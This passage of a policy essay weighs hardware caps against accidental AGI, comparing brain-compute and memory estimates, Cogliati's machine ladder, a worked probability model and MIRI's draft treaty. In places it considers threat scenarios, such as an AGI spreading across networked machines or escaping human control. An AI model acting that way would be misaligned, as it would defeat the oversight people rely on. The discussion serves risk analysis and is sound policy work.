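10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

The card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to the top of that range.

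One FLOP per spike is the weakest number in the calculation. Byrnes defends it with a model of nerve cells in which synapses do little more than simple AND and OR operations. He also argues that an AGI wouldn't need to imitate nerve cells at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes vastly longer. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990. A programmer struggled to imitate the console perfectly on a 3 GHz PC, which had about 120 times the clock speed of the 25 MHz PCs on which rougher imitations had run the same games well in the 1990s.

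Byrnes would cut the brain figure by a similar factor, perhaps 100, though he says he gives no justification for that number. This would lower the estimate to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, which is why he calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound.

The rough Super Nintendo programs worked because their programmers knew what the console was supposed to do, but nobody knows that about most of the brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) describes an experiment in which two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s processor. They could observe and change anything in it, but the methods still failed to give a meaningful account of how it processes information. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of a worm with only 302 nerve cells since 1986, yet as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated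 worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations.

### Higher estimates for speed

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods, of which he most trusts the one Byrnes adapted. It gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the upper end assumes 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second and 100 FLOP for each. A second method starts with the computing that software needs to roughly imitate a part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third derives an upper limit on the brain's computing from its energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information.

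Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that none of his methods directly measures the minimum, because the most efficient program might not work like a brain. He also assumes that memory and communication do not limit performance, so his figures alone cannot determine which actual computers would be enough.

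Other people think the brain does more computation per synapse than Byrnes estimates. David Dalrymple, one of the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI, argued in reply to Byrnes that each synapse does the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per second. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 gaming cards.

When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the public forecasting site Metaculus had predicted how much computing an AI with human abilities would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median prediction was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. On another Metaculus question, opened in 2019, 127 forecasters estimated that matching a human mind would take 9.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

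Byrnes considers 3 × 10¹⁷ at least 3,000 times too high and suggests two explanations. The forecasters may have assumed that AI will reach human level by getting bigger, without important new ideas. They may also have had an easier goal in mind than he did, since he thinks a huge language model might pass the Metaculus test without being able to do original science. Either way, much of the gap could come from different assumptions about software rather than disagreement about the brain.

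### How much memory

A computer that is fast enough may still have too little memory. Byrnes estimated the brain's stored knowledge by comparing it with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. GPT-3's parameters take 700 GB, and he guesses that compression would shrink them to about 100 GB with little loss. He then guesses that GPT-3 contains 100 times as much knowledge as any one person has about the things language models learn, such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects. One person's knowledge of these things would therefore take about 1 GB. He thinks this knowledge occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold around 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about 10 GB.

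The gaming card has 24 GB of memory, enough to hold the AGI's 10 GB of knowledge. It can read 1,000 GB per second, so it could go through all of that knowledge 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. He adds that people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment, since they often need a hint to remember something.

A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, a man who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte each, the books alone would take 9 GB, though Byrnes thinks efficient storage could reduce that to about 3 GB. In June 2024 he called his 10 GB figure "pretty shaky" and raised the limit to 100 GB. He kept his estimates of 75 and 85 percent, saying that he had already left room for such errors. That seems a little too relaxed, because an AGI that needed 100 GB would require five cards, or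 a slower arrangement that keeps most of its knowledge elsewhere in the PC.

His other correction distinguished what a brain knows from how much it could store. A learner may need room for many unlikely guesses about the world, in case one turns out to be right. This could explain why researchers get better results from training a large model and then compressing it than from training a small one. It also means a computer with enough memory to run a finished AGI might have too little to train it. Byrnes expects an AGI to keep learning while it runs, but thinks it would need the extra guesses less than 1 percent of the time.

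### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on AI and the brain, accepts that one graphics card is fast enough in principle, but argues in *Brain Efficiency* that it has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. The brain has around 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and at about 5 bits each they store 10¹⁵ bits, or 125,000 GB. Storing this would take about 1,000 graphics cards. Together, the cards could run about 1,000 copies of the mind at once, because the copies could share the same stored connections. That works out to roughly one card per mind, but running a single mind would still take about 1,000 cards.

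Ordinary computers need far more power than the brain to run a network of the same size because they separate memory from calculation. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and does the arithmetic with it, while a graphics card has to fetch every number from memory first. Cannell calculates that doing this 100 times a second for a network the size of a brain would take 300 kilowatts, compared with about 10 watts for the brain itself.

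In the comments under Byrnes's post, Cannell adds that a card reaches its advertised speed only when multiplying full tables of numbers. A table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, because most possible connections do not exist. He puts the real requirement on this kind of hardware at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program that skipped the zeros would still have to read 10¹⁴ bytes per second, a hundred times the card's maximum.

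All of this matters only if an AGI needs about as many stored connections as a brain has. Byrnes thinks the brain uses 1,000 synapses for each bit of knowledge because of how it is built, and that a program could store the same knowledge once. Cannell answers that a program that compresses its knowledge has to do more work each time it looks something up.

Byrnes used GPT-3 to test whether compact storage requires much more arithmetic. If it did, GPT-3 should have needed more computation than the brain. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for something like a single thought, counting one pass through the network to use it and one to learn from it, and that the tenth of the cortex that does similar work would use ten times as much in 0.3 seconds. Cannell recalculated, with about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, and judged the two roughly equal.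 That result still supports Byrnes, because GPT-3 has hundreds of times fewer connections than the brain and does not seem to need extra arithmetic to compensate. Cannell can still reply that GPT-3 is a much less capable mind. Another reader objected similarly that Byrnes assumes a language model already stores everything needed for human-level language.

*Brain Efficiency* is mostly about energy, space and signal speed. Cannell says in a footnote that he does not directly address how well the software suits important tasks. Even if the brain is close to the best possible machine for running its own kind of network, a different program might do the same work with much less computing. His argument is therefore stronger about the first AGI, if it resembles a brain, than about the minimum computing any AGI would need.

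| Estimate for running an AGI | Speed or machine | Gaming cards, by speed alone | Software it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, lower figure | A 286 | Far less than one | Written by a superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky, higher figure | A 1995 home computer | Far less than one | A century or more of human research |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at most | 1 | Three years of work on a known method |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more likely than not enough | 12 | The right software, however hard to make |
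| Dalrymple | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,200 | A program that matches the brain synapse by synapse |
| Cannell | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on graphics cards | 1,200 | A network as large as the brain |
| Metaculus median cited by Byrnes | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3,600 | Five years of progress after the first AGI |

The disagreement about memory may be the most important one for a cap. Even if Byrnes's AGI needed 100 GB, twelve copies would fit within the 1,280 GB that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves unmonitored, while Cannell's would need about a hundred times that limit.

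### Creating the first one

The human brain also gives an estimate of the computing needed for training. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. That total is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP used as a benchmark for 2026 models. One gaming card would take about 380 years to do that much computing, and the data centre with 100,000 H100s would take under three hours.

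Cannell reached a similar figure by a different method. He wrote that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a group of about 1,000 human-like agents on about 1,000 graphics cards in perhaps a month, for about $1 million. A thousand A100s running at full speed for a month perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Both estimates assume that someone already knows how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a child. Some people compare the brain a child inherits from evolution to the result of an enormous earlier training run. Byrnes mostly rejects that view and thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. But those trials would also use compute, as would every failed project before them. The 10²⁴ figure leaves all of that out, so it is not an estimate of the minimum compute needed today.

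It is probably not the minimum either. Forethought argues that people spend little of their lives on focused study, that better learning material is possible, and that evolution is unlikely to have found the best algorithm. It estimates that these improvements could reduce the compute needed by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, to between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰ FLOP. A gaming card performs 10²⁰ FLOP in two weeks and 10¹⁴ in just over a second. The 10⁷ FLOP/s home computer that Cogliati would allow could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP in four months. Forethought calls its estimates rough, and the low end is hard to believe, but the possibility means that a speed limit alone can't guarantee safety.

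A human brain does 20 times as much computation while developing from a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer as it does in one year of work. The writer Holden Karnofsky estimated that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year. The two ratios differ by a factor of about ten million, which Byrnes found puzzling.

The second ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. Training takes three times as much computing per token as running, so for a simple language model the ratio is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens it processes in a year. A model that trained on 10 trillion tokens and then writes ten tokens a second all year has a ratio of about 100,000, which is still 5,000 times the human ratio. Part of the reason must be that people need far less text. Cannell estimates that an older person has taken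 in about 10 billion words.

Byrnes has no good explanation for the rest. He mentions Carl Shulman's suggestion that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but that our ancestors died too soon for that to be useful. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap.

If an AGI's ratio were 20, a gaming PC that could run it could also train it. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years of childhood takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take one card 24 years or 24 cards one year. People could then create an AGI from scratch on hardware that nobody can trace. Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much, because even if only a few companies could train an AGI, someone would eventually leak it and others could modify it with little compute. That is a good reason to worry about the compute needed to run an AGI. But the ratio matters a great deal for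 an accidental AGI, because a leak can happen only after someone has trained the system. If training takes a data centre, the first accident can happen in only a few places, and a cap might prevent it.

### Cogliati's ladder of machines

Cogliati's 2023 post avoids choosing a single number. It ranks five computers by how dangerous they seem:

| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Cogliati's judgment |
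|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 2.5 × 10⁴ | 64 KiB | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 8 MiB | Probably safe from an accidental AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobby computer | 1.35 × 10¹⁰ | 4 GiB | Unknown, but thousands together are probably dangerous |
| Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer of 2011 | 8 × 10¹³ | 16 TiB | Probably dangerous |
| A top-ten supercomputer of 2023 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 TiB | Almost certainly dangerous |

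The fastest machine is 2.4 × 10¹² times as fast as the slowest, mostly because Cogliati wants to be nearly certain that the slowest is safe and the fastest is dangerous. Watson, which he thinks is probably dangerous, is 500,000 times as fast as the Cray-1, which he thinks is probably safe. That is still a very wide range for setting a legal limit.

For the supercomputer, he relies on an estimate that 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to simulate a brain. The machine is three times as fast, and he reasons that a program free to reorganise itself would use the speed better than a brain does. Two years later, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans* put brain simulation at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By that figure, the supercomputer would simulate a brain at a seventeenth of normal speed. It may well be dangerous anyway, since an AGI probably doesn't need to simulate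 a brain, but his "almost certainly" now needs a different argument.

The judgment about Watson contains a mistake. Cogliati says that Google trained LaMDA, a language model he considered close to AGI, at 123 trillion FLOP/s for 57.7 days, and concludes that Watson could have done it in under a year. But 123 trillion FLOP/s is the speed of one chip, and Google used 1,024 of them. They ran at roughly 56 percent of full speed, for a total of about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken Watson about 140 years. Watson could easily have held the finished model, which takes up about 550 GB, so it belongs on the dangerous side for running such a program but not for creating one.

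Cogliati gives two arguments for the Cray-1. The first is that a fruit fly's brain, with 100,000 nerve cells and about 50 million synapses, is roughly comparable to a Cray-1, and evolution has not produced general intelligence at that size. This is weak evidence, because evolution selected flies for surviving and reproducing. It also never produced an insect that plays chess, though a chess program needs less computing power than an insect's brain has. The second argument is that people have had computers like the Cray-1 for decades without creating an AGI.

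### Fifty years without an accident

This record is evidence that programmers could not easily create an AGI by accident on a computer of this class. If the chance of someone doing so were 5 percent each year, the chance of going 50 years without it happening would be about 8 percent. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, that chance would be 95 percent, so the record provides very little evidence against a risk that small.

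The 50-year record is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. A Cray-1 running at full speed since 1975 would have performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a gaming card can do in under an hour. For most of that time, nobody knew the methods behind current AI. Cogliati makes this point himself when he explains why more powerful computers have not yet produced an AGI either. Few people have tried the newest methods on hardware as weak as a Cray-1, so the record mostly covers methods that nobody would use now.

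Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the same kind of evidence at a much higher level of compute. It estimates the training compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would drastically change the world, and adjusts the result because training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced such AI. The adjustment makes sense for an estimate about current methods. Epoch AI treats its figure as a soft upper bound because someone may find a more efficient method than training large models to imitate human reasoning.

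Cogliati, writing as jrincayc, also has a more unusual reason to distrust the record, which is survivorship bias. Survivors will always find a history without an accident that killed everyone. He combines this with the many-worlds view of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, and believes that AGI accidents have already destroyed the solar system in some branches. He is fairly certain that such an accident was possible by 2010, and thinks it may have been possible by around 1985.

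Survival can be evidence about past danger, even though survivors can't observe their own extinction. Someone who has crossed an old bridge every day for thirty years has good reason to think it is fairly strong, because they would probably have survived a strong bridge but not a weak one. The argument that survival is no evidence is harder to dismiss under the many-worlds view, where some survivors exist however weak the bridge is. Whether those survivors should still count their survival as evidence depends on how one assigns probabilities to being in one branch or another, and philosophers disagree about that.

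Ngo raised a similar argument about nuclear war in the conversation with Yudkowsky, but nobody wanted to use it. Shulman, who was also taking part, called such claims "always dumb", and Yudkowsky was happy to do without them. Ngo and Yudkowsky then moved on, so nobody refuted the argument.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the philosophy, because survivorship hides only the accidents that kill everyone. If computers like the Cray-1 had been close to producing an independent AGI, people should have seen smaller accidents, such as a program that learned to spread and adapt but was stopped. For comparison, nuclear workers saw dozens of criticality accidents and survived to study most of them. The computer viruses of the 1980s and 1990s spread because people wrote them to, and they didn't learn. To explain the lack of smaller accidents, Cogliati would have to assume that nearly every AGI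 goes from harmless to deadly with nothing in between. He does allow that in some branches people survive because the AGI is benign enough, but nobody has seen a benign AGI either.

jrincayc also says that, if his theory is right, survivors should see repeated "AI winters", periods when progress and funding collapse, whenever computers and methods come close to AGI, because no one survives in the branches where the work succeeds. AI winters did happen, but investors' disappointment explains them just as well. Since 2010, the year by which he was fairly certain an accident was possible, computers have become far more powerful and AI has improved faster than before. If success had been deadly all along, survivors should mostly remember AI failing repeatedly in those years.

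## Why a cap above the proven limit may still reduce the risk

Estimates of the least hardware that could run an AGI differ by a factor of more than a trillion, so any cap that leaves people with useful computers might turn out to be too high. It could still be worth having. A speed limit of 50 km/h doesn't make fatal crashes impossible, but fewer people die than at 100. The argument for a cap of this kind has four premises:

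1. Nobody knows the minimum hardware for an AGI.
2. The more compute people have, the more likely it is that they have at least that minimum.
3. The cap binds, meaning that it leaves people with less compute than they would otherwise use.
4. Nothing else that the cap causes raises the risk by as much as the loss of compute lowers it.

If all four are true, a lower cap means less risk. The risk then reaches zero at the level that someone can prove safe, and it does not jump just above that level.

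In a footnote to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati writes that the probability of someone creating an AGI "seems very likely to increase" as more compute becomes available. Part of this is almost true by definition, since extra compute never takes an ability away. It is harder to estimate how much the probability rises between one cap and another, because that depends on where the minimum compute needed for AGI probably lies.

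It is easier to check whether a cap would constrain developers. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by Scher and colleagues, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and calls both only near the frontier. The treaty would therefore ban training runs of a size that developers already carry out. A cap of 10³⁰ FLOP would change nothing today, since the data centre with 100,000 H100s would need more than 300 years to reach it.

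### A worked example

The Global Priorities Project proposed a way to reason about problems, such as nuclear fusion, whose difficulty people don't know even to within an order of magnitude. It suggests a test for this degree of ignorance, which is that no tenfold range should seem more than 30 percent likely to contain the true difficulty. Someone this uncertain should have a wide, smooth spread of guesses, which they can treat as roughly flat on a logarithmic scale, so that each order of magnitude gets about the same probability. The project was writing about the effort needed to solve a research problem, but the same reasoning applies to an unknown amount of hardware.

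The numbers that follow are only an illustration. They take the two ends of Cogliati's ladder as the limits, so the minimum lies somewhere between the Commodore 64's 2.5 × 10⁴ FLOP/s and the 2023 supercomputer's 6 × 10¹⁶. For a cap of z FLOP/s:

chance that the minimum lies below z = log(z ÷ 2.5 × 10⁴) ÷ log(6 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 2.5 × 10⁴)

For a cap of 10⁹ FLOP/s, the speed of Cogliati's licensed machine, the formula gives a chance of 4.60 ÷ 12.38, or 37 percent. For a cap of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly more than the speed of one gaming card, it gives 9.60 ÷ 12.38, or 78 percent. Each tenfold cut in the cap lowers the chance by about 8 percentage points, whatever the starting cap.

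Lowering the cap causes more inconvenience when the cap is already low, though. A cut from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s affects people who own several data-centre chips, while a cut from 10¹² to 10¹¹ takes away many ordinary laptops. In this example both cuts lower the chance by the same 8 points, which is a good reason to think a fairly high cap can be worth having even if a very low one is not.

An even spread is just a way of writing down ignorance, and people who know more, or think they do, will get different answers:

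| Where the minimum probably lies | Chance that it is below 10⁹ FLOP/s | Chance that it is below 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the range, evenly | 37% | 78% |
| 80% likely in the lower half of the range | 59% | 91% |
| 80% likely in the upper half | 15% | 64% |
| Evenly, but never below a Cray-1 | 9% | 68% |
| Evenly, with the top of the range raised to 10²¹ FLOP/s | 28% | 58% |

The halves meet at about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The second row suits readers who find Yudkowsky's 1995 home computer plausible, and the third probably suits those who start from the brain. The Global Priorities Project describes a similar case, in which people know one slow but reliable way to do something and aren't sure that a faster one exists. Their guesses should then cluster near the slow way, which here would be simulating a brain. The fourth row overstates the evidence by treating fifty years of uneventful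 Cray-1 computing as proof.

Lowering the cap from 10¹⁴ to 10⁹ reduces the risk in every row, by between 30 and 58 points. The reduction equals the probability that the minimum compute needed for AGI lies between the two caps. There would be no reduction if the minimum were certain to lie below 10⁹, because neither cap would rule out an AGI, or above 10¹⁴, because both would. In the second case, the lower cap would take away people's computers without making them any safer.

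These are the chances that an AGI is possible under the cap. The chance that somebody builds one by accident is smaller, because they would also have to find the right program. The example is based only on speed. It gives a 21 percent chance that Cogliati's home computer, at 10⁷ FLOP/s, is fast enough, yet he considers that machine very likely safe because it has so little memory. A better calculation would spread the probability over speed and memory together, but nobody seems to have a good basis for one.

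Under the even spread, there is a 95 percent chance that an AGI could run on the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, which perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The treaty's protection therefore has to come mainly from its limit on training. MIRI acknowledges that this limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is "a gamble" that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute, using the algorithms and data available before the treaty. The gamble is better than the 95 percent figure makes it look, because developers have already trained many models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and none has permanently escaped human control. As long as methods stand still, the cap would keep developers to amounts of compute that others have already exceeded.

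### An AGI on weaker hardware

A cap might also make an accident less harmful. In his 2023 post, Cogliati reasons that some level of AGI is roughly equal to a human, and that an AGI with more computing power is more likely to be vastly above that level. He adds that the same program would be about a million times smarter on Watson than on a Cray-1.

The figure is about right as a comparison of the machines. Watson is 500,000 times as fast and has about two million times the memory. But if the program is the same and fits in the Cray-1's 8 MiB, it can't use Watson's extra memory. It can only run faster, and only if its work can be divided well among Watson's processors. At best, it would do a year of Cray-1 computation in about a minute. A mediocre mathematician who could do a year's work in a minute would be extremely useful, but might still never prove a theorem that needs a better idea.

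AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) points out that nobody knows how an AGI's performance would grow with extra hardware, and that the answer depends on how performance is measured. If each doubling of hardware added 20 IQ points, as AI Impacts supposes for illustration, Watson would be 19 doublings, or about 380 points, ahead of the Cray-1. That is far less than a million times any score, but AI Impacts adds that even 20 points above the smartest human might be enough to answer scientific questions that thousands of researchers have failed to answer. "A million times smarter" therefore has no clear meaning, and a much smaller advantage could matter just as much.

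Slow growth of this kind is common in programs that search through possible plans. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* explains that the number of possible plans multiplies with each step, so if every extra step of foresight adds about the same benefit, the total benefit grows only with the logarithm of the effort. With ten options at each step, a program that can examine 500,000 times as many plans can look between five and six steps further ahead. That would be a decisive advantage in chess, but it might be worth very little in a conversation with a suspicious system administrator.

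Cogliati, writing as jrincayc, has given a better version of the argument that doesn't depend on one program getting smarter. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and some supercomputers use 20 megawatts. If computers became as energy-efficient as brains, a 20-megawatt machine could do the work of a million brains, and he thinks a million brains working together really well could probably out-think all of humanity. This depends heavily on how well they work together. A million people don't usually cooperate that well, but copies of one program could share what they learn far more easily than people can.

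The same point holds for Byrnes's estimate that an AGI needs at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. By speed alone, the data centre with 100,000 H100s could run almost a million copies of it, while a machine capped at 10¹⁴ could run one. A machine capped at 10⁹ would take about 270 years to do one day's thinking, so people would have plenty of time to notice and turn it off. A cap has this benefit even if it is above the minimum an AGI needs. However, if the one copy gets onto a network, it can spread to other people's machines, and a cap on each machine doesn't limit the number of machines.

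### Fewer and slower experiments

Researchers find new AI methods partly by trying them, which takes compute. A cap should therefore also slow the discovery of methods that would make AGI possible below the cap.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the best direct evidence on caps, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Half could still have been developed if every project had been limited to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and half if every project had been limited to eight H100s at once. It also found that the compute needed for the more demanding improvements doubles every year, so a fixed cap may hinder more of them in future.

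A cap could still bring a large benefit by reducing how much developers gain from each algorithmic discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute, more than time, may explain most of the measured improvement in algorithms. It attributes most of the improvement from 2017 to 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes bring greater gains in larger training runs. Under a cap, researchers might still have invented them on small machines, but would have gained much less from them.

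A simple economic model gives a more hopeful answer about the pace of research itself. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats AI progress as the product of two inputs, researchers and compute, that can only partly replace each other. In one of its examples, adding more and more AI researchers while compute stays fixed speeds up progress by at most a factor of 32. That ceiling fits a formula in which both inputs count equally:

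pace = (½ × compute^(−0.2) + ½ × researchers^(−0.2))^(−5)

The formula gives a research pace of 1 when both inputs, researchers and compute, are set to 1. With the same number of researchers, a tenth of the compute gives a pace of 0.28, and a hundredth gives 0.06. If that is right, a cap that cut compute to a hundredth would slow research by a factor of 17.

The model and the historical record don't agree very well. The catalogue of 36 improvements seems more trustworthy because it records what people actually did, while the formula's value of −0.2 is an assumption. But the catalogue covers only pretraining, and only caps that would leave researchers with powerful machines. GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ FLOP to train, and one computer limited to 10⁹ FLOP/s would need about 30,000 years to do that. Caps as low as Cogliati's would end most experiments with modern AI, but a cap like the treaty's would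 end few of them, so MIRI also wants to restrict the research.

### Delay and prevention

One objection is that a cap above the true minimum compute for AGI only delays the problem, because if an AGI is possible beneath the cap, someone will eventually build one by accident.

Suppose that without a cap the chance of an accident is 2 percent a year, and that a cap lowers it to 0.5 percent. The chance of at least one accident in n years is 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ. Over 30 years that comes to 45 percent without the cap and 14 percent with it. Over a long enough time both figures approach 100 percent, as the objection predicts:

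| Years until something else removes the danger | Chance of an accident at 2% a year | Chance of an accident at 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 30 | 45% | 14% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 78% |

A delay prevents the accident altogether if people find a lasting solution in time. If they learn in year 30 how to build an AGI safely, or how to recognise a dangerous training run before it starts, the cap will have permanently lowered the total risk by 31 percentage points. If they never learn, the cap will still have given everyone more time, an average of 200 years before an accident instead of 50. However, assuming a steady 0.5 percent yearly chance overstates the cap's benefit, since better methods would raise that chance.

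Much therefore depends on how people use the time. Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses this in an essay on capability restraint, his term for any deliberate slowing of AI development for safety. He would use the time mainly for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so he hopes AI systems will do much of the work. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, would rather use the time to make people more intelligent and leave the problem to them. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, because it involves developing the biology, creating the enhanced people, and waiting for them to do the research at human speed.

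A lower cap makes some of this work harder. Carlsmith notes that a system of restraint that relies on automated research must allow capable AI systems and the compute to run them. Cogliati's proposal would allow neither. His limits would give people the most time to solve the problem, but leave them with little more than mathematics and the small experiments he suggests with chess programs and cellular automata. The treaty, with its higher cap, would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so safety researchers could still study them.

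Delay also does harm if a safe and very capable AI could cure diseases or protect people from other catastrophes. Carlsmith puts the background risk of death at 0.75 percent a year, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1 percent a year. He calculates that even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of waiting is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

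Carlsmith contrasts this with a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people alive today and concluded that a delay of more than a few years would usually hurt them. The two disagree partly about the yearly risk of death, which Bostrom puts at 2.5 percent, and partly about future generations. Carlsmith thinks ignoring them would be a glaring moral omission. On either view, what matters is how fast the danger falls during the delay. A cap doesn't change that by itself, so a government that imposed one without funding safety research would do little to reduce the danger.

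Carlsmith doubts that an international limit could hold for decades, mainly because secret projects could keep improving their algorithms. But he thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident that a limit would last a few years, and that the first years would be the most valuable for research anyway. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also concedes, in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, that limits on compute won't work forever, since people could study existing models and use what they learn to design more efficient ones.

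### Too strict or too high

The policy paper behind an earlier draft treaty, which Andrea Miotti and a co-author published in 2023, suggested letting one international consortium exceed the cap. A reader of the treaty objected that if the cap is so low that exceeding it is surely harmless, countries will want to do so for their own important projects, and if it is so high that nobody can be sure, it isn't safe for the consortium to exceed it either.

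This is a fairly convincing argument against the exemption. An accidental AGI comes from not knowing what a training run will produce, and an international organisation doesn't know that any better than a company does. Although one exempt project would do fewer dangerous runs than fifty competing ones, each run would still be dangerous.

The same reasoning is much weaker when used against caps in general. The argument that any limit is either needlessly strict or too high to be safe for anyone assumes that each level of compute is simply safe or unsafe, and that people ought to know which. In the worked example, an AGI might be possible under a cap of either 10⁹ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but the chance is about twice as high under the second. People could only learn afterwards that a cap had been stricter than necessary, and it would still have been a sensible precaution, like fire insurance on a house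 that never burns down.

If Anyone Builds It argues that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. It proposes making it illegal for a private person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. If that limit is too low, some interesting projects can't go ahead, but this affects few people because nine of the chips cost at least $270,000. If the limit is too high, the book warns, "everyone dies". MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

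For a cap of eight H100s this is a strong reply. It gets weaker as the cap gets lower, because lower caps do more harm, which the fog comparison leaves out. Braking delays the driver by a few minutes, but giving up every computer faster than a Cray-1 would damage medicine, science and practically every business. Cogliati himself says that an immediate total ban would throw the world into chaos, and that people also need computing power to deal with other dangers such as climate change. If only the danger of setting the cap too high mattered, the argument would support a cap as low as a Commodore 64. People who use it to support a higher cap should acknowledge that they are already weighing the harm of restricting computers against the risk.

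A cap also has a practical lower limit. In the comments under MIRI's post, a reader considers it possible that 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to build a superintelligence. One H100 could perform that much computation in a little over a day. The reader writes that stopping every such run would be very impractical, so people should make a plan that doesn't depend on it. This is sensible, because if so little compute is enough, no treaty anyone is likely to sign would help. That possibility lowers the chance that a cap will succeed, but it is no reason to reject a cap that would work if the minimum compute needed is higher.

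Some supporters of restraint want a formal proof of safety, or near-complete agreement among experts, before lifting restrictions on development. Carlsmith thinks this standard could be a mistake even in an ideal world, because other dangers continue during the wait. Similarly, when imposing a cap, how much risk it removes and what people give up for it matter more than whether someone can prove it safe.

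### Whether others would hold back

A cap works only if people obey it, and the usual worry is that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Many people describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other side does.

Carlsmith uses a simple example to show why a race to superintelligence may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country believes that human extinction is 50 percent likely if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent likely if its rival does, and 10 percent likely if neither hurries. If the rival is racing, the country has a reason to race too. If the rival is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which only an enormous benefit from winning could justify. Holding back is then in each country's interest as long as it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists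 call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare instead.

The example is more encouraging than real politics, as Carlsmith admits. It assumes that both governments believe in the danger. A government that thinks accidental AGI is impossible would see no reason to slow down and wouldn't want an agreement. Still, the example shows that assuming the other side will cheat can cause the race that both sides fear.

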